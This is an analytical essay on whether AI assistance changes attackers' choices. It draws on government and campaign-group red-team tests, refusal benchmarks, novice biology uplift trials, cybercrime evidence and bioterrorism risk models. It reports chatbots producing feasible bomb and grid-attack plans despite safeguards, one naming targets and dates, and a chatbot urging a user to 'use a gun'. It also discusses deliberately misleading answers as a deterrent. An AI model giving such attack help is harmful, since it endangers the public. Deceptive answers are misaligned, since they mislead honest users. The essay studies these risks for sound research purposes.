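The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, left more choices open when it covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026. It randomly assigned each platform to one of two scenarios, according to its November 2026 report, *Artificial Intelligence* (GAO-27-108814). In one, the user wanted to build an improvised bomb that could cause mass casualties, and in the other, the user wanted to attack the electrical grid and cause economic harm. Safeguards reacted in every test, but all four platforms still produced plans that GAO judged feasible, each in under 12 hours. GAO says the information was not new, but the platforms assembled it in hours rather than the weeks or months it might otherwise have taken.

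GAO set the aims, and the platforms supplied specific targets and times. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that the two bomb plans named a hotel parking garage and a convention centre, on dates when public events were scheduled. For the grid, the platforms also proposed the weapon, a drone in one case and firearms in the other. GAO ran each platform only once, so its results don't show whether the same request would produce the same target again.

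A suggestion like this can determine an attacker's choice of target without making anything seem more feasible to him. A man who wants to kill a crowd, but has no particular one in mind, may accept the first plausible place to avoid having to look for one. The suggestion would then have determined whom he attacked without making him more ambitious. His ambition would have changed if he had been planning to attack a small bar and switched to the convention centre because the plan made it look manageable.

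Some attackers would ignore a chatbot's suggested target. The September 11 plotters kept their target for years and changed the weapon, and someone with a grudge against one school already has a target. Attackers who start from a weapon or a death toll have more reason to consider the suggestion. GAO asked the platforms about causing mass casualties, so their proposals of public events are unsurprising. Testing what they propose to someone with only a vague wish to hurt people would be more useful for studying casualty aims.

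The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, came closer to this in a test it published in March 2026. IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* describes an exchange in which Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, told a user to "use a gun" on a health insurance executive. The chatbot suggested the weapon without being asked for a method.

CCDH's chief executive, Imran Ahmed, wrote that a user can move from "a vague impulse" to an actionable plan within minutes, ASIS International reports. But the users in this test were CCDH's own testers, and they asked increasingly specific questions. Gizmodo quotes a refusal in which a chatbot noted that the tester had asked about revenge on bullies, then school stabbings in Europe, then a map of a particular school, and then where to buy knives nearby. The test therefore shows which chatbots will go along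 with a user who is already escalating, but not whether any of them would cause a real person to escalate.

### Uneven refusals

Chatbots could also influence attackers' choices by refusing some requests more often than others. Tech Against Terrorism's *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026) presents a July 2026 benchmark that tested 27 models with almost 2,500 prompts based on real terrorist uses. The models fully refused 57 percent of the prompts, and about a third of the responses gave usable help beyond what a web search would easily find. The models refused around 80 percent of requests about explosives, but only about a third of those about blades, improvised chemical weapons and acquiring firearms.

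A simple calculation shows how this might steer someone's choice. Suppose a man is equally willing to use a bomb or an improvised chemical weapon. He asks one question about each and pursues whichever gets an answer. If the two refusals are independent, the possible results are as follows.

| Answers he gets | Chance |
|---|---|
| Chemical weapon only | 53% |
| Bomb only | 7% |
| Both | 13% |
| Neither | 27% |

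Among people who get an answer about only one of the weapons, almost nine in ten would be left with the chemical one. The real effect would probably be much smaller, because few attackers are indifferent between weapons, an answer may be useless, and a refused user can look elsewhere. The rates are also averages over many models, and a model that answers one kind of question may be more likely to answer the other. The two open models in the benchmark that had lost their safety controls complied with 89 and 100 percent of requests, so refusals would hardly steer their users.

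If steering occurs, it won't necessarily make attacks worse. An attacker who switches from a bomb to a knife will usually kill fewer people, and one who switches to a chemical weapon may well fail. A switch to firearms is more worrying, because a person who would have struggled with explosives might succeed with a gun. Breivik killed many more people by shooting than with his bomb.

An attacker might also take a refusal as a sign that the weapon works, which would make it more attractive to him, or that the company is watching, which would make going ahead seem riskier.

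Nobody has shown that uneven refusals change what real attackers choose. The benchmark consists of single questions in English, involves no real users whose choices could change, and covers only 26 of the 151 uses that Tech Against Terrorism has identified. The organisation thinks longer conversations would reveal greater danger, but they could also give a chatbot more reason to be suspicious, as in the refusal about the school.

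Experts who spoke to DW about the benchmark disagreed over how much this kind of help matters. Adam Hadley, who directs Tech Against Terrorism, thinks people who lacked time, resources or ability can now get much further, much faster. Rueben Dass, a terrorism researcher in Singapore, expects more attacks involving AI but doubts that AI will make attacks much more numerous or successful. Even if Dass is right, AI could still change which weapons attackers use.

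### What novices achieved and what they believed

Trials with novices can record people's beliefs as well as their results. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial in a physical laboratory. The trial tested whether novices could use AI to do laboratory work that they could not otherwise do, according to a post by one of the paper's authors for the evaluation group METR (2026). Participants spent eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on tasks that resemble steps in making a virus, using non-pathogenic substitutes. All had internet access, and a randomly chosen half also had the leading AI models of the time.

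Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices biology problems to solve on a computer, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. The study was only partly randomised, because ten participants alternated between working with and without AI.

| Trial | Novices | Assigned task | Result | Beliefs recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 | Laboratory work | 5.2% finished the core tasks with AI, 6.6% without | Whether AI helped, or would have |
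| Zhang and colleagues | 57 | Biology problems on a computer | About 17% correct with AI, 5% without | Confidence in answers, at intervals |
| Gupta and colleagues | 527 | Written attack plans | Material help with radiological plans only | Experts' ratings of the plans |

Zhang and colleagues report a 4.16-fold gain in accuracy, but that figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5 to 17 percent, which is closer to a threefold gain. The laboratory result is weaker evidence against a benefit from AI than it looks, because so few people in either group finished. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

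Smaller trials add little evidence. Gupta and colleagues list a 2025 laboratory pilot with ten people, whose results tended to favour AI, and an Anthropic trial with eight to ten people in each group, in which the company's best model raised scores by a factor of about 2.5.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, concludes from the two larger biology studies that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. This could affect attackers' ambitions, because an attacker would choose a weapon while AI seemed most capable and discover its limits only after committing himself. Those limits may also be shrinking, since the review cites later research in which newer models could guide a user accurately through related virus work.

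The computer study measured both confidence and performance. People with AI were more confident at every interval, which was partly justified because they did better, but both groups were overconfident. When people using AI said they were completely certain, they scored about 45 percent on average, compared with 35 percent for equally certain people without it. AI also led participants to express more frustration in their written responses, despite their greater confidence.

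This is good evidence that AI can raise both people's ability and their confidence in it. But the participants were judging whether they had answered a set question correctly, and a person can be confident in an answer about virology without wanting to act on it.

Between the second and eighth weeks of the laboratory trial, people with AI came to think it had helped them less, while people without it increasingly believed it would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27 percent would finish with AI and 12 percent without, overestimating both how well novices would do and how much AI would help them. An attacker might therefore choose a harder plan because of AI's reputation, then become discouraged after weeks of using it.

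Participants in the trial by Hong and colleagues could choose which tasks to attempt, subject to some prerequisites, and could work on several at once. Those with AI were more likely to start tasks and got further at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. AI may have made the tasks look more approachable, or it may only have helped people get through the initial planning faster. Because the researchers had set every task, starting one did not mean that a participant had adopted a larger goal.

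Zhang and colleagues suggest that plausible but misleading answers might deter misuse better than refusals, because they raise users' confidence while directing them to methods that fail. Such answers would be deliberate false affordances. They could save lives by keeping attackers busy with weapons that will never work. They could also give attackers more ambitious aims, which they might then pursue with a system that really helps. Honest users who triggered the policy by mistake would get wrong answers too.

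### An experiment that lets people choose

Researchers could safely study whether AI assistance changes people's goals by using harmless projects. Suppose they offer 580 volunteers a choice of building a lamp, a weather station or a small walking robot, with prizes of $20, $60 and $200 for finishing within a month. The volunteers first say which project they would pick, how likely they think they are to finish each one, and which they would pick if they were certain to succeed. The researchers then give an AI assistant to a random half of the volunteers and ordinary internet access to the rest. After exploring for a few hours, everyone makes a final choice and starts building.

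If volunteers say they would still pick the lamp even if success were certain, they prefer it. If they would switch to the robot, they had avoided it because it looked too hard. AI should change the choices of many volunteers who were put off by the difficulty, but few of those who prefer the lamp.

If 20 percent would choose the robot without AI and 30 percent with it, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

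7.84 × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.7) / (0.3 − 0.2)² ≈ 290

where 7.84 is the standard multiplier for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. This is about as many people as Amazon recruited, and the volunteers would need no laboratory.

The building stage would reveal false affordances. Suppose a volunteer has a 90 percent chance of finishing the lamp, which makes it worth $18 to him on average. An assistant persuades him that he has a 25 percent chance of finishing the robot, which would make it worth $50. If his real chance is 5 percent, the robot is worth only $10, so the assistant has led him to choose a more ambitious project with a lower average payoff.

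Further groups could test the other two influences. In one group, the assistant would refuse to help with one of two equally difficult projects, and the researchers would see whether people switched to the other project. In another group, the assistant would suggest a project that was not on the list.

A clear effect would show that AI makes some ordinary people more ambitious, but not what proportion of violent people would react the same way. The volunteers would not face prison or have to keep the robot secret, and they would lose little if they failed. Some would choose the robot because they enjoy a challenge. A negative result would not rule out a dangerous minority either. If one person in a thousand responded strongly to AI, a trial of 580 people would more likely than not include no such person.

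Researchers could instead repeat Amazon's study and let the participants choose the weapon and target. But this would only show what students imagine an incel would choose, and it would require hundreds of people to spend a day comparing ways to kill. Casualty aims are even harder to study, because no harmless goal is equivalent to wanting more deaths. Researchers can use a larger prize to represent a more valuable result, but a volunteer who decides to build a bigger robot has no moral barrier to overcome.

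## Cybercrime: whether AI leads attackers to larger targets

Cybercriminals already choose how ambitious to be, as participants in the harmless experiment with lamps and robots would. They can attack a dentist's practice or a multinational company, and many have had AI assistance for several years. Most want money, so their aims are easier to infer than a terrorist's.

Their attacks are also frequent. In a ransomware attack, criminals lock or steal a victim's data and demand payment. The security company NCC Group counted 583 of these attacks worldwide in November 2025, or about 19 a day (*Cyber attack methods evolve in November despite attack volume plateauing*, 2025). That daily figure is higher than the number of CBRN events START has recorded in any whole year since 2017.

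Large numbers make changes easier to see. The 2 percent fall from October to November means little, because chance alone would typically move a count of this size by 4 percent or more. But a lasting rise of 20 percent would be clear within a month or two. Outsiders can also compare victims by revenue, staff and defences. One group, Qilin, carried out 17 percent of the November attacks, so a researcher could track its victims over time to see whether it moved to larger ones.

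The records still have gaps because victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations and attackers publish little about their failures. If small-time criminals started attacking large companies and nearly always failed, few people would know.

### Why cheaper attacks reach smaller and larger victims

The choice model applies to a profit-seeking criminal if money replaces harm. An attack is worth p × R − c, where p is the chance that the victim pays, R is the payment and c is the cost of the attack, including the criminal's time. Suppose AI cuts c to a tenth and changes nothing else.

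| Victim | Payment | Chance of payment | Cost without AI | Profit without AI | Profit with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small shop | $2,000 | 5% | $200 | −$100 | $80 |
| Medium-sized firm | $50,000 | 2% | $600 | $400 | $940 |
| Large company | $2 million | 0.1% | $5,000 | −$3,000 | $1,500 |

Without AI, only the medium-sized firm is worth attacking, because the shop has too little money and the large company takes too much work. AI makes all three worth attacking, so the range of victims widens to include both smaller and larger targets.

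The criminal can attack more than one kind of victim, whereas the lone attacker in the earlier example had to choose between a knife and a biological weapon. If the criminal is short of money, he has a reason to stay with medium-sized firms, because they bring him almost $16 for each dollar he spends, compared with $4 from the shop and $3 from the large company.

AI's effect on the choice of target depends heavily on the work it can't do. Suppose every attack includes $100 of human work, such as negotiating with the victim and collecting the payment. With AI, attacking the shop then costs $110 and loses the attacker $10, while attacking the large company still earns him $1,410. Any human work that remains therefore protects small victims much more than large ones.

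Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* that language models will soon change the economics of cyberattacks. Attackers have usually looked for a hard-to-find flaw in software with millions of users, then used the same method to make money from every victim. A language model could instead find thousands of easier flaws in products with only thousands of users. A thousand flaws in products with 5,000 users each would expose as many people as one flaw in a product with 5 million. A model could also tailor the attack to each victim, which might increase how much each one pays.

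Both changes make neglected victims more attractive to attackers, and many of those victims will be small. Carlini and colleagues showed that such attacks were close to practical with the best models of 2025, though some were still too expensive to use widely. They expect the incentive for these attacks to grow as models become cheaper.

An increase in attacks on small firms can hide an increase in attacks on large ones. Suppose criminals successfully attack 100 firms a year, one of them large, and AI helps them successfully attack 1,000, five of them large. Large firms would suffer five times as many successful attacks, but their share of the victims would halve, from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. A researcher who looked only at the typical victim would conclude that criminals had moved to smaller targets.

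### Volume uplift and target uplift

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, by researchers at SaferAI and other organisations, estimates the size of such changes. It models nine kinds of attack and calculates the expected yearly harm from each using the number of attackers, how often each attacker strikes, the chance of success and the damage a successful attack does. Unlike a fixed-intent profile, the model lets AI change all four factors.

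The researchers define volume uplift as

volume uplift = (attackers with AI × attempts per attacker with AI) / (attackers without AI × attempts per attacker without AI)

If 100 attackers make 10 attempts each in a year, and AI raises this to 150 attackers making 12 each, total attempts rise from 1,000 to 1,800, a volume uplift of 1.8. The uplift would also be 1.8 if the original 100 attackers made 18 attempts each, so the figure doesn't show whether AI attracted new attackers or led existing ones to make more attempts.

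Target uplift, a move to larger victims that AI makes possible, has no formula. To look for it, the researchers compared ransomware attacks on small and large firms, and sabotage of small and large infrastructure sites. They estimated the number of attackers and successful attacks without AI, with the AI of autumn 2025, and with a more advanced system that could complete every task in two hacking benchmarks. The main results for seven of the nine scenarios follow.

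| Scenario | Estimated effect of AI |
|---|---|
| Phishing by amateurs | Largest rise in expected harm with 2025 AI; one of the two largest volume uplifts |
| Data theft using bought passwords | The other of the two largest volume uplifts, but no better chance of success with 2025 AI |
| Ransomware, small firms | More attackers and many more successful attacks |
| Ransomware, large firms | Hardly any more attackers; a modest rise in successful attacks |
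| Sabotage, small infrastructure | Successful attacks grow more than at large sites |
| Sabotage, large infrastructure | Attackers increase relative to small sites, mainly with the more advanced AI |
| Espionage by the most capable states | Fewer attacks and less expected harm with 2025 AI |

The ransomware results do not clearly show that AI leads attackers to larger targets, since most of the growth is in attacks on small firms. The infrastructure results suggest that it might, because more attackers turn to large sites, although successes grow less there than at small sites. If these estimates are right, some attackers will become more ambitious before they become much more successful. The researchers say the question needs more direct modelling.

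A clear increase in attacks on large victims could come from new attackers rather than from existing ones moving up from small victims. Suppose 100 criminals attack small firms and 10 attack large ones. If 20 of the 100 move up, the numbers become 80 and 30. If 20 newcomers start with large firms, the numbers become 100 and 30. The number of criminals attacking large firms triples in both cases, but in the second nobody has changed targets. The model estimates each scenario separately and doesn't track attackers from one to another.

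It also leaves out the most dramatic changes of target. The researchers dropped combinations of attacker and target that they considered unrealistic, such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure, and assumed that an attacker's type and method determine his intent. No scenario therefore includes a hobbyist who tries to attack a power station because of AI.

### How far to trust the estimates

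The starting figures for a world without AI come from historical data and case studies, and an expert reviewed each scenario. The changes caused by AI are all estimates. For ransomware against small firms, the estimates came from nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts the researchers approached. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers asked the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five invented experts, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

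Human and language model estimates for the same ransomware scenario were mostly similar for probabilities, but the model's estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 percent lower. The finding that few additional criminals would attack large firms is based on the model's estimates, so human experts might have predicted more.

The use of a language model also helps explain why espionage attacks fall. It reasoned that AI tools could mislead the spies and get in their way, although it accepted that such skilled operators would probably limit these problems. The rest of the explanation is statistical. For quantities like the number of attacks, the model roughly calculates an average as

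(lowest value + 4 × most likely value + highest value) / 6

Suppose the three values without AI are 10, 20 and 200 attacks a year, which gives an average of about 48. With AI, the values are 15, 22 and 40, which gives an average of about 24. The most likely number has risen from 20 to 22, but the average has halved because the estimates no longer include a very busy year. The language model often narrowed its ranges in this way, so the fall is poor evidence that states would spy less if they had AI.

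### What criminals on open forums do with AI

Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, examined discussions of AI on underground cybercrime forums that anyone can join. Their main sample contained 97,895 threads from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to December 2025. They analysed 3,203 of these closely and later extended the study to 10 July 2026.

Most of the criminal uses the researchers found were in schemes that already relied on automation and earned little from each victim or customer. People used AI to fill ad-funded websites, run social media bots and write messages for romance scams. Some schemes brought in only a few hundred dollars a week, and AI helped people run them on a larger scale. The forums contained no real discussion of new kinds of victim, apart from speculation about news reports and some minor talk of websites whose owners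 had built them carelessly with AI. Those websites were easy targets but not large ones.

AI also did little to help novices become hackers. Criminals could already copy scripts or pay others for tools and services, so programming skill had not been the main obstacle. They still had to manage customers, avoid detection and collect the money. From January 2026, large numbers of forum members began using Claude for programming, but many announced a finished project and then complained that they couldn't make money from it. This supports the assumption in the earlier example that each victim still requires some human work.

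Romance scams show another way that AI could change the choice of victim. Some scammers used AI to talk to more people at once, while others used it to give a few people more convincing attention. Forum members thought the volume of automated messages had made victims suspicious, and that some potential victims now preferred a chatbot's company. Some scammers discussed moving to fewer victims who would each pay more. AI had made mass scams less profitable, much as metal detectors made hijacking less attractive, but had not made richer victims easier to deceive.

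Hughes and colleagues argue that if AI had transformed cybercrime, people would be selling AI-based tools and guides on cybercrime forums. This is convincing for tools, since sellers need customers, but less so for the choice of victims, because someone who discovers how to extort a large company has little reason to tell his rivals. The study also excludes invitation-only groups, which may include many of the people able to attack large companies. It is therefore better evidence that ordinary forum members had not moved to larger targets than that no attackers had.

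There is no reliable count of the members who did attempt something harder. Hughes and colleagues had a language model label the threads in which AI had helped someone overcome a barrier, but almost all of its detailed labels were wrong, so they did not use them. They are sceptical of laboratory demonstrations like those of Carlini and colleagues, because what works for well-equipped researchers may not improve a criminal's business.

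AI developers' threat reports can cover groups that don't post on open forums. Hughes and colleagues discuss an Anthropic report that espionage groups used coding assistants to coordinate ordinary open-source tools on a larger scale. A rebuttal suggested that many of these attempts failed. Developers seldom release the data behind such reports, and each sees mainly what happens on its own service. A report that a low-skilled offender attacked a large organisation would show that such attempts happen. To show target uplift, it would also need to include evidence of whom he was attacking before he had AI.

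### More attacks in the autumn of 2026

The forum data end shortly before the best official evidence of a change begins. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* that it had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that attackers were combining software meant for testing an organisation's defences with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models.

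These systems work faster than people, search more thoroughly and cost little to run. But the weaknesses they exploited were not new, and the NCSC said the tools gave a typical attacker no capability he couldn't already get. Good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks the NCSC had seen. Its finding is mainly about a higher volume of attacks and lower costs, and it did not report that victims had become larger.

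The size of the increase is uncertain. Three weeks earlier, Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported that AI was uncovering far more software flaws, but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks exploiting them. Victims may have discovered some attacks late, or attackers may have switched to AI for attacks they would have made anyway. Kobie (2026), in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity*, reported that by 1 December some security companies were turning away clients and blaming a rise in AI-assisted attacks, though others in the industry disagreed.

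At least one victim was large. Martin writes that Artex, one of the new tools, was reportedly behind an attack that compromised the European Commission in October. The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use Artex. If a state was responsible, it may have wanted to break into the Commission for years before it had Artex. An attack by a criminal gang that had previously attacked only small firms would be a much better example of AI leading attackers to larger targets.

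Attackers who search everywhere may also reach large organisations without setting out to. If each computer system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a forgotten password or similar mistake, a firm with 10 systems has about a 1 percent chance of having at least one, while an organisation with 5,000 systems has a chance of more than 99 percent. When searching takes a lot of effort, most of these mistakes go unnoticed. Once AI makes searching easy, a criminal might find a way into a very large organisation and only then decide what to demand from it.

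Whether an organisation has installed security fixes may therefore matter more than its size. In an earlier forecast, the NCSC expected that by 2027 AI would increase attacks on systems whose owners had not installed them. Small firms may be slow to install fixes, but so may large hospitals and old factories.

SCL's *The Cybersecurity Trace Brief* describes attackers who break into the weakest company in a supply chain to reach a bigger organisation. A record that lists only the small supplier would miss the attackers' real target. A victim's size is easier to measure in cybercrime than intent is in terrorism, but it can still be a poor guide to what an attacker wanted.

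In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), a rare official opinion on attackers' aims, the NCSC considers AI unlikely to change hostile actors' goals fundamentally, but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. This fits the evidence so far, although a gang that is always after money could still move from small firms to large ones as AI improves. In December 2026 the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, whose title suggests that evidence from even a few months earlier may already be out of date.

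### Where the comparison with terrorism breaks down

A criminal earns more from every additional victim who pays, so he has a reason to use AI to attack as many as possible. A lone terrorist, by contrast, often expects to die or go to prison after one attack, so he can't spend years comparing the results of stabbings and biological attacks.

Cybercriminals also lose little when an attempt fails. A criminal who makes 10,000 attempts, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, can expect about ten victims. A terrorist who can attack only once would almost certainly fail at those odds. An assistant that reduces the effort each attempt takes, without raising its chance of success, is therefore very useful to the criminal but much less useful to the terrorist.

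Cybercriminals also make repeated attempts, so they quickly find out when AI has misled them. False beliefs about what AI enables them to do should therefore distort their plans for less time than they would distort the plans of a terrorist preparing an unfamiliar weapon.

Most cybercriminals do not aim to kill. A larger company is worth more money to them, and a thief who moves from a $50,000 ransom to a $2 million one may feel no worse about it. Cybercrime can show how people respond when a more valuable target becomes easier to attack, but it offers almost no evidence about whether being able to kill more people makes anyone want to.

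The help that AI replaces is different too. Cybercriminals could already buy tools, stolen passwords and technical support, so a chatbot may add little. There is no comparable open market in expert help with biological weapons, so AI could make a bigger difference to people seeking them. But AI can carry out much of a cyberattack itself, and far less of the physical work behind a biological weapon. Because these differences have opposite implications, the modest changes on criminal forums can't simply be assumed to apply to bioterrorism.

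Sabotage of critical infrastructure would be a closer comparison, because the attacker may want disruption or physical harm instead of money. The NCSC's *Cyber chief*, published in November 2026, warns that Britain faces AI-powered attacks of this kind within two years. A saboteur who had only attacked small water plants before using AI to attack a national grid would be good evidence of a shift in ambition. But serious sabotage is much rarer than ransomware, so researchers would lose the large number of cases that makes cybercrime useful to study.

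## How risk estimates treat intent

In the cyber risk model, AI could change both the number of attackers and how often they succeed. Estimates of bioterrorism risk also need to account for the number of attackers, because a laboratory trial can show that a chatbot helps novices but not how many novices want to cause an epidemic. Righetti (2025) tried to supply that number in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, written for GovAI, a non-profit that studies AI policy. His method converts a trial's result into an expected number of deaths a year.

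### The GovAI model

Righetti considers attacks in which one person, or a group of up to five without outside direction, makes and releases a virus that kills more than 10,000 people within three years. He multiplies six numbers:

expected deaths a year = A × L × O × R × E × D

A is the number of people with a given level of education and enough money for the equipment. L is the share of them who could make a known virus in a laboratory, and O is the share of those who could also get the materials, avoid the police and carry out the attack. R, the only term that measures intent, is the share who would spend at least a month of a given year trying to cause an epidemic. E is the chance that a release starts one, and D is the number of deaths if it does.

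The table gives his central values for three groups. Where there are two values, the second applies if AI passes two tests. A trial would have to find that AI enables an extra 10 percent of people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM) to make an influenza virus within three months. Expert judges would also have to rate AI-assisted attack plans as satisfactory.

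| Group | People (A) | Able in a laboratory (L) | Also able to carry out the attack (O) | Would try in a year, per million (R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhDs in laboratory biology | 150,000 | 20% → 40% | 67% | 0.3 |
| STEM graduates | 20 million | 1% → 11% | 26% | 0.03 → 0.06 |
| Others | 200 million | 0.1% → 1% | 26% | 0.01 → 0.02 |

With E still at 20 percent and D at 2.5 million, AI raises the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.15 percent to about 1 percent, and expected deaths from 2,000 a year to 14,000, if nobody adds safeguards. Righetti's 90 percent range for the yearly chance is wide, at 0.02 to 1.4 percent without AI and 0.15 to 12.75 percent with it. The largest laboratory trial so far found no clear benefit from the AI of mid-2025, so the estimate with AI describes a possible future system.

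Intent can therefore change in this model. Righetti doubled R for STEM graduates and others because more people might try if they knew that AI greatly improved their chances. He left R unchanged for PhDs. He also left A unchanged, although he notes that AI could reduce how much money an attacker needs.

### How much the doubling matters

Righetti's results come from simulations that draw each number from a range. Multiplying his central values gives slightly different totals, but it lets the reader separate the effects of ability and intent.

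| Yearly chance of an epidemic | Intent unchanged | Intent doubled, except among PhDs |
|---|---|---|
| Ability without AI | 0.16% | 0.20% |
| Ability with AI | 0.69% | 1.14% |

Doubling intent adds only 0.04 percentage points if people's abilities stay the same, because few of the newly willing people could make a virus. If AI gives many more of them that ability, the same doubling adds 0.45 points. Nearly half of the total increase therefore depends on an assumption about intent that has almost no evidence to support it.

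Righetti finds a similar interaction when the changes are larger. If about 10 percent of STEM graduates could make a virus, and nothing else changed, expected deaths would stay below 10,000 a year. If one in a million STEM graduates tried each year, but their ability stayed the same as now, expected deaths would stay below 33,000. With both changes, expected deaths would exceed 100,000. He warns that leaving out such interactions could lead to a large underestimate.

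The doubling doesn't account for what the new attackers would otherwise have done. Some might have planned a stabbing, so their switch to a virus would be a shift in ambition and would mean one fewer simple attack. Others might have done nothing. The model counts both groups the same way and doesn't subtract the stabbings that would no longer happen.

### Where the figure for intent comes from

R is the hardest of the six numbers to estimate because nobody has carried out an attack of this kind. Righetti considered which people who had sought chemical or biological weapons might have pursued an epidemic if they could. A colleague's list suggested about 2.5 such cases between 1970 and 2024. He also compared epidemic terrorism with mass shootings, serial murder, plots against American presidents and airline pilots who deliberately crashed their planes.

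Another method started from beliefs instead of attacks. Righetti estimated that about 450,000 Americans might endorse views whose extreme versions could justify causing an epidemic, then used the behaviour of jihadists, the far right and environmental activists to guess how many would try to cause one. This gave about 0.1 attempts a year among 210 million American adults, with a range of 0.006 to 1.7.

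The paper's figures for intent are inconsistent. The estimate in an appendix is that about one person in a billion would seriously try in a given year, but the main model uses about one in 33 million for STEM graduates (0.03 per million). The comparison with presidential assassins may explain part of the gap. The main text gives their rate as about one in 10 million people a year (0.1 per million), while the appendix gives one in 400 million, 40 times lower, based on the same 32 plots.

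An error that affected all three groups equally would cancel out when comparing the risk with and without AI, but an error for only one group can substantially change AI's estimated effect. Suppose the appendix's rate is right for everyone except the PhDs, and AI still doubles that rate. AI then raises the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.12 to 0.28 percent. The risk roughly doubles instead of rising sevenfold, because most of the danger still comes from PhDs, whom AI helps less.

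The true rate could also be higher than public records suggest. About eight ricin incidents in the United States have become public this century, roughly one every three years, but some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year in the country probably intend to use ricin. Governments may know of attempts they never disclose.

Righetti may also have counted some of AI's effect on intent twice. If the baseline already includes past attackers who would have sought an epidemic weapon had it been easier, they can't also be among the extra people who try when AI makes the work easier. A historical count of actual attempts would avoid this problem but leave out everyone who was put off by the difficulty.

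### How long attackers persist

An attacker who has decided to make a virus may still give up. Righetti estimates, from the planning times of past plotters and several other comparisons, that about half of those still working give up each time the total effort doubles. Among people who work for at least a month, the share still working after t months is therefore about 1/t, or roughly a third after three months and a twelfth after a year. This estimate covers only people who have already started, so it can't predict how many would start if an attack became easier.

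It does show how AI could lead to more finished weapons without changing anyone's original aim. If AI cut a year's work to three months, about four times as many of those who began would still be working when the weapon was ready. Righetti includes persistence in his estimate of L, but he assumes AI does not change how long people are willing to continue. An assistant that kept a discouraged attacker working would increase the risk further.

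### What forecasters assume about intent

Forecasters can avoid estimating intent separately by giving a single figure for the total risk. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 specialists in biology or biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting world events, for the Forecasting Research Institute. The median specialist put the chance of humans causing an epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people in 2028 at 0.3 percent. This rose to 1.5 percent if AI could match a leading team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025.

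Participants could assume that AI would change attackers' intent, but the survey's headline results don't show which of them did. The fivefold rise, from 0.3 to 1.5 percent, could mean that the same number of attackers succeed five times as often, or that twice as many succeed two and a half times as often. The survey also counts laboratory accidents as human-caused. If accidents made up 0.1 percentage points of both figures, the risk from deliberate attacks would have risen sevenfold, from 0.2 to 1.4 percent.

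In a separate question about intent, survey participants estimated what share of each group would spend at least a month in 2026 trying to create an epidemic weapon. The typical answer for biology PhDs was about one in 100,000, more than 30 times Righetti's own figure. Two participants gave answers as high as one in 1,000, and Righetti suspects that some people misunderstood the question. The question covered only the rate in 2026, so the answers don't show how that rate would change if AI made success more likely.

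In a later survey, reported in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked forecasters to suppose that AI raised novices' success at laboratory tasks from 5 to 25 percent. The median forecast of a major human-caused outbreak rose from 0.3 to 0.7 percent. If all the risk came from novice attackers and their number stayed the same, the forecast should have risen fivefold, and by more if AI also drew in new attackers. Forecasters may have thought that AI assistance would hardly change intent, but they may also have attributed most of the risk to accidents or experts, or expected obstacles outside the laboratory to limit the effect.

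Eleven specialists and superforecasters also reviewed Righetti's model and entered their own values. Their median estimates were slightly lower than his, at 0.1 percent without AI and 0.6 percent with it. One reviewer considered raising the intent figure for the AI scenario but decided that would be "too speculative". Another expected attempts to become more common in every group, perhaps most among STEM graduates.

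Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, divide the harm from catastrophic terrorism into the number of attempts, the chance of success and the severity of each attack. They stress that they estimate only the direction of each change, not its size. They think AI help with planning is likely to increase both attempts and the chance of success, but that skills spreading from war zones are unlikely to increase attempts. They expect more attempts with AI because it enlarges the pool of capable people, which could happen without changing what anyone wants.

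### How AI developers treat attackers' aims

AI developers' thresholds mostly concern what a model can do for someone who already wants a weapon. OpenAI warned in 2025 that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The warning covered the attacker's skill and the kind of weapon, but not how many novices want such a weapon or whether the help would lead more of them to seek one.

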